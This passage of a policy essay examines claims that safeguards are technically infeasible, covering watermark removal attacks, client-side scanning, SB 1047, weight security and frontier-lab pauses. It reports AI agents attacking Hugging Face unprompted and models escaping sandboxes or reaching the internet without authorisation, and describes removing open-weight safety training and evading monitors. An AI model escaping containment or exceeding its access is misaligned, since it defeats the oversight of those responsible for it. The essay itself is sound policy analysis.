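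Editing weakens the watermark. Suppose an AI-generated passage of 200 tokens was 75% green, and paraphrasing reduced this to 62.5%. Whether the watermark has survived depends on the z-score the detector requires. The figures below treat each token as independent.

| z required | Green tokens needed, out of 200 | Human passages wrongly flagged, per million | Paraphrased AI passages caught |
|---|---|---|---|
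| 3 | 122 | About 1,150 | About 70% |
| 4 | 129 | About 25 | About 30% |

A teacher who might accuse a student of cheating should probably require a z of 4 or more. Someone looking for networks of fake accounts might prefer 3 and check each result by hand. Longer passages make the choice easier, since a detector that requires a z of 4 would catch nearly every 800-token passage with the same share of green tokens. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result for text that people had heavily paraphrased. The detector needed about 800 tokens on average to recognise it, with a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000.

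A watermark need not make text noticeably worse. In a study of nearly 20 million responses from the Gemini chatbot, Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that users rated watermarked and unwatermarked answers about equally (*Scalable Watermarking for Identifying Large Language Model Outputs*, 2024).

Deliberate attacks damage watermarks much more than ordinary editing does. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (2023), Xuandong Zhao and colleagues added noise to marked images and had a generative model reconstruct them. This removed 93% to 99% of the marks made by one of the more resilient schemes, whereas older attacks had removed at most 3%. Watermarks that change an image's overall structure resisted this attack better. But Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner then attacked watermarks of that type in *UnMarker* (2025) and reduced the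 best detection rate to 43%. Developers may have improved their watermarks since then, so these percentages may not hold for products on sale in late 2026.

### What the impossibility results assume

In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Hanlin Zhang and colleagues try to prove that, under certain assumptions, no improvement can produce a "strong" watermark, one that nobody can erase without badly damaging the content. Their attacker needs a tool that makes small random changes to a text or image and another that checks whether the result is still good. She repeatedly makes changes, keeping those that preserve the quality, until she reaches what is nearly a random choice from all the good answers to the original prompt. A detector that flagged most of those answers would also flag a great deal of human work, so a detector with few false positives must miss her version.

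The attacker needs neither the secret key nor a model as good as the one that produced the original. But the proof assumes that her changes can turn one good answer into practically any other. That may be true of an essay about spring, but it is less plausible for a short text with only a few acceptable versions. The result concerns deliberate removal, so it does not apply to a mark that only has to survive cropping and compression, or catch people who don't try to remove it.

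A second result concerns detectors that look for signs of AI in unmarked text. In *Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?* (2023), Vinu Sankar Sadasivan and colleagues consider a detector that sees one human text and one AI text and has to say which is which. Let D measure how far the two sources differ, from 0 if they produce the same texts equally often to 1 if they never produce the same text. The best possible detector is right with a probability of at most

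1/2 + D − D²/2.

If D is 0.2, the limit is 68%. The limit is severe only if AI writing closely resembles human writing. Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that small differences add up, so a detector that sees enough text from the same source can still do well. Watermarks are designed to increase D, although paraphrasing can reduce it again. The code of practice makes detectors of unmarked content optional because its drafters considered such detectors immature.

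A developer's claim that "robust watermarking is infeasible" may be true if "robust" means proof against a patient attacker with good tools, but it is probably false if the word means that most marks on long texts should survive casual rewording. Choosing between these requirements means deciding which attackers matter, how many human authors a detector may wrongly flag and how much quality users should give up. Article 50(2) doesn't specify any of these. The code calls for resistance to removal "to the extent technically feasible", which repeats the article's condition without explaining it.

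### Scanning encrypted messages

In the British dispute over encrypted messages, the two sides disagree about what a safeguard must preserve. In services such as Signal and WhatsApp, only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt a message, so the company cannot search messages on its servers for images of child sexual abuse. One proposed solution is client-side scanning, in which software on the phone checks each image before encryption, usually by comparing its digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images.

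The Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, order a service to use accredited technology to find such material, even in private messages, if Ofcom considers this necessary and proportionate. Signal and WhatsApp said they would rather leave the country than weaken their encryption. In September 2023, shortly before the bill became law, the minister Lord Parkinson told the House of Lords that Ofcom could issue an order only where it was "technically feasible" and the technology met minimum standards of accuracy. Some newspapers reported this as a retreat. The government replied that it had changed neither its position nor the bill.

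Each side could believe it had won, because the minister did not say what other requirements the technology had to meet. Scanning phones for known images was feasible in the ordinary sense, since Apple had already designed a system to do it in 2021, but doing so while keeping every message secret from everyone except the sender and recipient is a different requirement.

Dozens of British security researchers had argued in an open letter that July that the second requirement contradicts itself, because no technology can both keep information from third parties and share it with them. If "secure" means that no third party learns anything about a message, they are right, regardless of what anyone thinks of privacy. Like the theorem about fair prediction, the argument holds only for the exact definition it uses. A scanner that reports only illegal images isn't secure by this definition, but its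 defenders would say that those images should be reported.

In *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), Harold Abelson and colleagues objected more broadly that scanning software gives criminals and hostile states something new to attack on every phone, that users cannot easily check which images are on the forbidden list, and that a government could add political material to it. In *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (2022), Shubham Jain and colleagues altered more than 99.9% of the images they tried so that the scanner missed them but people could still see what the images showed.

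Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, who held senior technical posts in British intelligence, disagreed in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022). They found no reason why client-side scanning could not work safely in many situations, though they thought it needed more research. Supporters of scanning often go further and say that the researchers who object to it are defending privacy, which is a value, and presenting it as an engineering limit.

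That reply is partly right. Apple abandoned its system in 2022, and later explained that it was not practically possible to build one without endangering users' security and privacy. Claims of this form combine three statements that need different kinds of support:

- Scanning reveals something about messages to a third party, which follows from what scanning is.
- Scanning makes attacks, mistakes and misuse more likely by some amount, which researchers can investigate.
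- That amount is too much, even if scanning would protect some children, which is a judgement of value.

The researchers' expertise covers the first statement and part of the second. Engineers can say that the software would not stop a government from adding political images to the list, but whether a government will do so is a prediction about politicians. The phrase "cannot be done without weakening security" is a technical finding if it summarizes the first two statements. Shortening it to "cannot be done" turns it into a value judgment.

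Supporters of scanning also make a value judgement when they call a scanner accurate enough. If people send 10 billion images a day through a service and a scanner wrongly flags one in a million, it will flag 10,000 innocent images a day, some of them family photographs that strangers might then examine. Under the Act, a minister sets the minimum standard of accuracy after advice from Ofcom. This gives the choice to an elected politician, as the separation view would recommend, but it also means that an order can become "feasible" because the minister accepts more mistakes.

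The Act also requires the measures in Ofcom's codes of practice to be technically feasible, and states that what is feasible for one provider may not be for another of a different size or capacity. The European Commission takes nearly the opposite position in its guidelines on marking. A small company that cannot afford a safeguard might therefore call it technically infeasible under the Act but only disproportionately expensive under the guidelines.

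The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes abuse images, criticised Ofcom for excusing services from taking down illegal material when this isn't technically feasible. It feared that the exemption would give companies a reason not to develop the means to remove it. Someone who designs a service so that she cannot see its content is in a similar position to Southwood's borrower, who burned the book she had promised to return. The comparison is imperfect because encryption, unlike burning the book, also protects people from thieves and abusive governments.

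According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material*, by late 2026 Ofcom had strengthened its rules on detecting such material. It also planned to consult in 2027 on directing certain services to use specific technologies, instead of only asking them to consider whether automated tools were appropriate. The Act bars Ofcom's codes from recommending that services scan private messages with automated tools, so scanning encrypted messages would still require an order under the separate power. Before issuing one, Ofcom would have to decide whether a scanner that finds the images but ends the secrecy of the messages counts as technically feasible.

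## When AI developers say a safeguard cannot be met

Ofcom is at least independent of the companies whose claims it would have to judge. A developer of the most capable AI models that calls a safeguard impossible usually holds most of the evidence, and where no law applies, it also decides what to do next. Its claim may combine facts about the technology with assumptions about cost, delay, danger and what rival companies will do.

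### Shutting down a model that anyone can copy

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut such a model down fully before they began training it. Before releasing it, they would have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as a biological weapon that caused mass deaths or a cyberattack that did at least $500 million of damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

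Opponents said that open-weight developers could not comply. These developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist, argued that a developer cannot control what others do with a model, and compared it to an electric motor, whose maker cannot guarantee that nobody will build it into a bomb. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University objected instead to the burden on other people, writing in *Fortune* that programmers would hesitate to build on models that someone might switch off.

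The final bill defined a full shutdown as stopping training and stopping the models that the developer controlled. An open-weight developer could do this by turning off its own machines, even though it could not recall copies from strangers' computers. Like the National Coal Board in *Edwards*, opponents who kept citing the shutdown rule had shown at most that developers could not meet a stricter requirement than the one in dispute.

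The duty to prevent critical harm was a more serious obstacle. Earlier drafts required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause such harm, but legislators changed this to "reasonable care" shortly before the final vote. Pranav Gade and colleagues had shown in *BadLlama* (2023) that they could remove the safety training from one of Meta's open-weight models for less than $200. A developer that relied only on training its model to refuse dangerous requests therefore had little basis for assuring anyone that the model would keep refusing them once it was published.

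That claim was about known methods, which have since improved. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological threats from a model's training data so that it never learned the material. The model withstood 10,000 steps of further training on such text, far more than earlier safeguards had. It could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt, so the method protects against only some misuse.

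The other questions concern losses, rivals and risk. If companies stopped publishing their largest models, researchers and small firms would lose something, and economists could try to estimate how much. Some opponents also assumed that Chinese companies would publish comparable models anyway, which is a prediction about rivals. A developer could delay publication until better safeguards exist. The bill left it first to the developer, and then to the courts, to judge whether the remaining danger was "unreasonable".

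Anthropic, which would have had to comply, wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. This is weak evidence about open-weight developers, because Anthropic does not publish its weights. When Newsom vetoed the bill, he objected that it singled out large models whether or not people used them in risky settings, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. He did not base the veto on infeasibility.

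### Keeping weights from the most capable states

A developer whose weights are stolen loses control of the model as completely as one who publishes them. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. The top level, SL5, should stop most of the highest-priority operations by the most capable states. They described such an operation as about 1,000 experts spending years on one theft, with a budget of up to $1 billion and access their government has built up over decades. They concluded that no company could yet reach SL5 and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

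This claim is more complete than most because it specifies the agent, the date and the attacker, although saying "most" operations leaves the required chance of success vague. It also assumes that the company keeps using the model. A company could protect its weights from almost anyone by putting the only copy on a disk in a vault, just as the warehouse owner could park her carts.

Nevo and colleagues recommend limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold a model's weights. If the weights fill 2 terabytes and the company sends its users 40 gigabytes of text a day, a thief who took over all of that traffic would need 50 days to extract the weights. A thief who had to hide the stolen data in 1% of the traffic would need nearly 14 years. But the company's researchers may want to copy the whole model between buildings several times a day, which the same limit would prevent. Engineers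 can calculate how long a theft would take under each limit, but that calculation doesn't settle how much the company should slow its research for the added security.

The missing parts of SL5 include special hardware and completely isolated networks that would take years to develop, so when a company could reach SL5 depends partly on when it starts. Anthropic's recent steps give a rough idea of what moving toward SL5 involves. In November 2026 it postponed training its next model, mainly to improve the security of its weights and its alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend), according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted in Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026). Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company has begun to require computing clusters with strictly limited access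 for its most sensitive models and is replacing outside software with its own where it can. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Those figures show that a company could do much more than it had been doing, even while RAND's top level remained out of reach. They measure effort, so they don't show which level Anthropic has reached. 18,000 repairs could mean that its systems are now very secure or that they used to be very insecure.

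### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic described the safeguards it would need for increasingly capable models and pledged to pause training if it could not put them in place in time. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

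Anthropic gave several reasons, and they need different kinds of support.

| Premise | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| Tests often cannot show clearly whether a model has a dangerous ability | Technical, with an unstated standard of proof |
| No company can reach SL5 alone | Technical, for a given agent and date |
| Governments have not made rules that would bind every developer | Political fact, which may change |
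| If careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace | Assumption about rivals |
| A company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models | Cost, and partly an assumption about rivals |
| The world would be less safe as a result | Risk, by the argument from offsetting risks |

Only the first two premises concern what anyone can build. They support the conclusion that Anthropic could not meet the higher requirements by itself, but they don't show that it was unable to pause. The old policy required the company to stop if it could not provide the safeguards. To justify continuing, Anthropic therefore needed the premises about rivals, which are the hardest to check. A pause might let a reckless competitor take the lead, or it might embarrass competitors into pausing as well.

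Anthropic could have kept the pledge and weakened the safeguards until it could meet them, but it said this would have defeated the policy's purpose. That is a fair defence of its candour, since readers can now see what the company thinks is needed and what it is willing to do alone.

Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told *Time* that the change showed methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models' abilities. He also feared that without fixed thresholds the danger might grow gradually, with no single moment to set off an alarm. His first point agrees with much of Anthropic's technical case, but could lead someone to the opposite practical conclusion.

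Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, had anticipated the problem. They propose seven criteria for grading companies' safety policies from A to F, and one of the seven is feasibility, or how difficult it is for the company to keep its commitments. They included it to avoid cases in which a developer relies on a safeguard and then discovers that it cannot provide it. Graders consider three things:

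- how hard the commitment is, including whether the necessary science exists, whether it will exist in time and whether anyone has done the same before
- whether the company has people with the right knowledge and experience
- whether the company allocates enough time, money and talent.

The first two concern what a company can do, but the third also depends on what it chooses to do. A rich company that spent nothing on its commitments would therefore get a poor grade for feasibility, even though it could easily keep them. On Estlund's account of ability, such a company is like Bill, who can take out his rubbish but doesn't. A reader who sees an F for feasibility needs to know whether the cause is a lack of scientific knowledge or a small budget.

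A company could also raise its grade for feasibility by promising less. Alaga and colleagues guard against this with a separate criterion, credibility, meaning whether the policy would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it. They accept that the ideal policy might rule out training any frontier model until someone can formally verify that it is safe. Anthropic's revision probably made its policy more feasible and less credible. The rubric doesn't determine whether that was an improvement, because it gives the criteria no weights. Its grades also depend partly on value judgments, because graders must decide whether a company's effort is "commensurate with the stakes".

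### Whether the frontier can slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,100 current employees of AI companies signed a statement warning that AI systems that automate AI research might advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them, so the world might need "the option to buy time" by slowing the whole industry. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, signed the statement and published its text. The signers said this option did not yet exist because each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and because the world lacked the technical and governance tools to control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole.

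The first reason is about motives and incentives, which explain why companies don't slow down but don't show that they can't. The second is that nobody has a method yet. Hamlin pointed out that this kind of infeasibility can be a reason to look for a method, and the signatories drew that conclusion.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) agreed in September that developers should slow down. He was worried by how much AI had begun to speed up AI research, and by the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without instructions to do so. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well, but he stressed that "pacing does not mean halting". He proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits,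 and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He noted that some coordination between companies would be "legally challenging" without government support. That obstacle is a soft constraint, since governments can change the laws that create it.

In a second essay, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a halt or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons:

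- authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first
- AI will bring great benefits
- it is possible to build AI safely, and Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

All three are reasons to think a pause is undesirable. The benefits of AI and the possibility of building it safely have no bearing on whether anyone can pause. The first reason could also support the claim that a pause is infeasible, but only if we also assume that nobody can get authoritarian states to pause too. The essay's promise to stop also implies that Anthropic, at least, could stop.

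In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if all the relevant parties joined it. If it would, the dispute is about whether an agreement is achievable. If it wouldn't, Mowshowitz argues, the difficulty of reaching an agreement hardly matters, and Amodei should base his case on AI's benefits and his confidence that developers can build it safely. Mowshowitz says Amodei's essay doesn't explain that confidence or how Anthropic would discover that it was mistaken.

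Governments opposed a slowdown partly because of what they wanted. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Alberto concludes that a slowdown won't happen. He may be right, but a prediction that two governments will refuse to agree is not evidence that they can't. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports a more limited claim by Elon Musk, who thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new abilities from the public.

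### What one company can do alone

A company may say that it "cannot" pause unless its rivals do. Suppose it gives the possible outcomes the following invented scores, with higher scores for outcomes it prefers.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 4 | 0 |
| Company continues | 3 | 2 |

The company would most like both itself and its rival to pause, but it fears pausing alone. If q is the probability that the rival pauses, pausing has an expected score of 4q and continuing has one of 3q + 2(1 − q), so pausing is better only if q is above 2/3. Evidence about the rival could change the company's decision even if its technology and values stayed the same, and providing such evidence is one purpose of placing evaluators inside companies. But if the company scored continuing alone at 5 instead of 3, pausing would never be better, whatever the value of q, and only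 a rule or a penalty could change its decision. In both versions the company is able to pause, and when it says it "cannot", it means that it expects to regret pausing.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seems to think his company's position is like the first version. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes a staff meeting where he discussed a voluntary joint pause with rivals, though agreement might be difficult. Amodei wants a law as well. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) quotes him as saying that legislation is "the only way to ensure widespread compliance".

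Meanwhile, both companies stopped some work on their own.

| Start | Company | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 (announced) | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it meant to release | Two weeks |
| August 2026 (announced) | OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Not stated |
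| November 2026 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve its successors | 14 days after training |

Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Reinforcement learning is a later stage, in which the model practises tasks and developers reward good results. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) links the August pause to an unreleased model that had escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) adds that the company held back its largest training run while it strengthened its safeguards. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) gives the length of the first pause,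 and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the date the large run resumed.

Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the September pause followed another escape, in which an internal model got unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that this pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that the company paused without knowing whether other developers were following comparable standards.

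Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining from November to January, although no incident preceded the delay, and said it would wait longer if its security and safety work was not good enough by then. The Straits Times reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models. It continued smaller-scale research, which UA.News says will make up for some of the delay. Dozens of technical staff moved to safety, security and similar work, and more than 100 others were due to follow.

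The 14-day wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, systems that could fully build their own successors might increase the risk of humans losing control. Amodei recommends that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If AI exactly doubles the pace, a company that used none for 14 days would do 7 days' worth of its usual research and fall 7 days behind. Anthropic may keep using its older models, so the true loss is probably smaller. A 90-day wait would likewise set it back at most 45 days. Anthropic has not claimed that it couldn't manage the longer wait, and The Straits Times attributes the gap to pressure from competition and investors.

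These cases show that a leading developer can stop major training for a few weeks. Anthropic delayed its next model in the same month it went public, when it had strong reasons to avoid bad news. The cases are much weaker evidence that a developer could pause for a year, which would give rivals time to catch up and staff time to leave. They are also weak evidence that the whole industry could halt, which would require some way to check on every developer, including those in China.

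### Being unable to comply as a reason not to deploy

In *Make AI Safe or Make Safe AI?* (2024), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes "red lines", things that no AI system may do, such as copying itself without permission or breaking into other computers. Developers would have to show before release that their systems would not cross them. Many developers would answer that nobody understands large language models well enough to show this. Russell thinks this is a reason not to release the models, rather than a valid objection to the requirement. A drug company that could not work out how to test a medicine would not expect permission to sell it untested.

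A developer can always comply with a safeguard requirement by not deploying the system. It may be unable to comply and also sell the product, but the need to sell the product comes from what the developer wants.

The strongest reply is that a system nobody can prove safe is not necessarily dangerous, and that a strict enough standard of proof would rule out things we are right to use. Butler and Finelli showed that no practical amount of testing could demonstrate the reliability that regulators want from flight-control software. Airliners fly with such software anyway, because regulators accept other evidence, such as how carefully engineers designed and checked it. If regulators had insisted on proof by testing, they would have grounded aircraft that turned out to be very safe. If this reply is right, a requirement that nobody can meet may be badly chosen, and a regulator who keeps it has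 in effect banned the product and should defend the ban openly.

The reply is a good reason to examine the standard of proof, but it helps AI developers less than it helps aircraft makers. Engineers can check flight-control code line by line against narrow, written specifications, but nobody can do that with a large language model. Regulators also have more to rely on than an absence of proof, since OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers in July 2026, something Russell would forbid.

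The argument about less careful rivals may be a reason for one company to go ahead, if the facts support it, but it is not a valid objection to a regulator who can apply the same rule to every company.

### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI moved some way towards Russell's position in September 2026, when it proposed that developers should have to make a safety case before training continues. Such a case normally has to show that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). The proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer at an earlier stage than Russell's rule does, which makes the argument harder to write. A developer who has not finished training a model does not know exactly what it will be able to do. The "context" also changes from a product with known users to the company's own laboratory,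 where an unfinished model might escape or help to build its successor.

OpenAI gave more detail in November. It wants developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they go beyond each of a series of capability thresholds, and it suggests using perplexity, together with other tests, to locate the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p),

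where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives it 1/3 has a perplexity of 3. Lower is better. Once everyone has agreed on a test text and on how to divide it into tokens, engineers with different values should get the same figure. Without that agreement the figures mean little, because the same model will predict a legal contract better than a poem.

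Developers can use perplexity to show that a model has crossed a threshold, but not to determine where the threshold should be or what they must do before crossing it. For the first threshold, OpenAI would concentrate on monitorability, which is roughly how well people can keep track of what a model is doing. Suppose a developer plants 1,000 simulated acts of sabotage and its monitors catch 950. If the developer says it cannot catch more with present methods, that is a technical finding that outsiders could check. Training stops until the methods improve if the standard is 990, but continues if the standard is 900. OpenAI accepts that applying such standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment", and says that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence.
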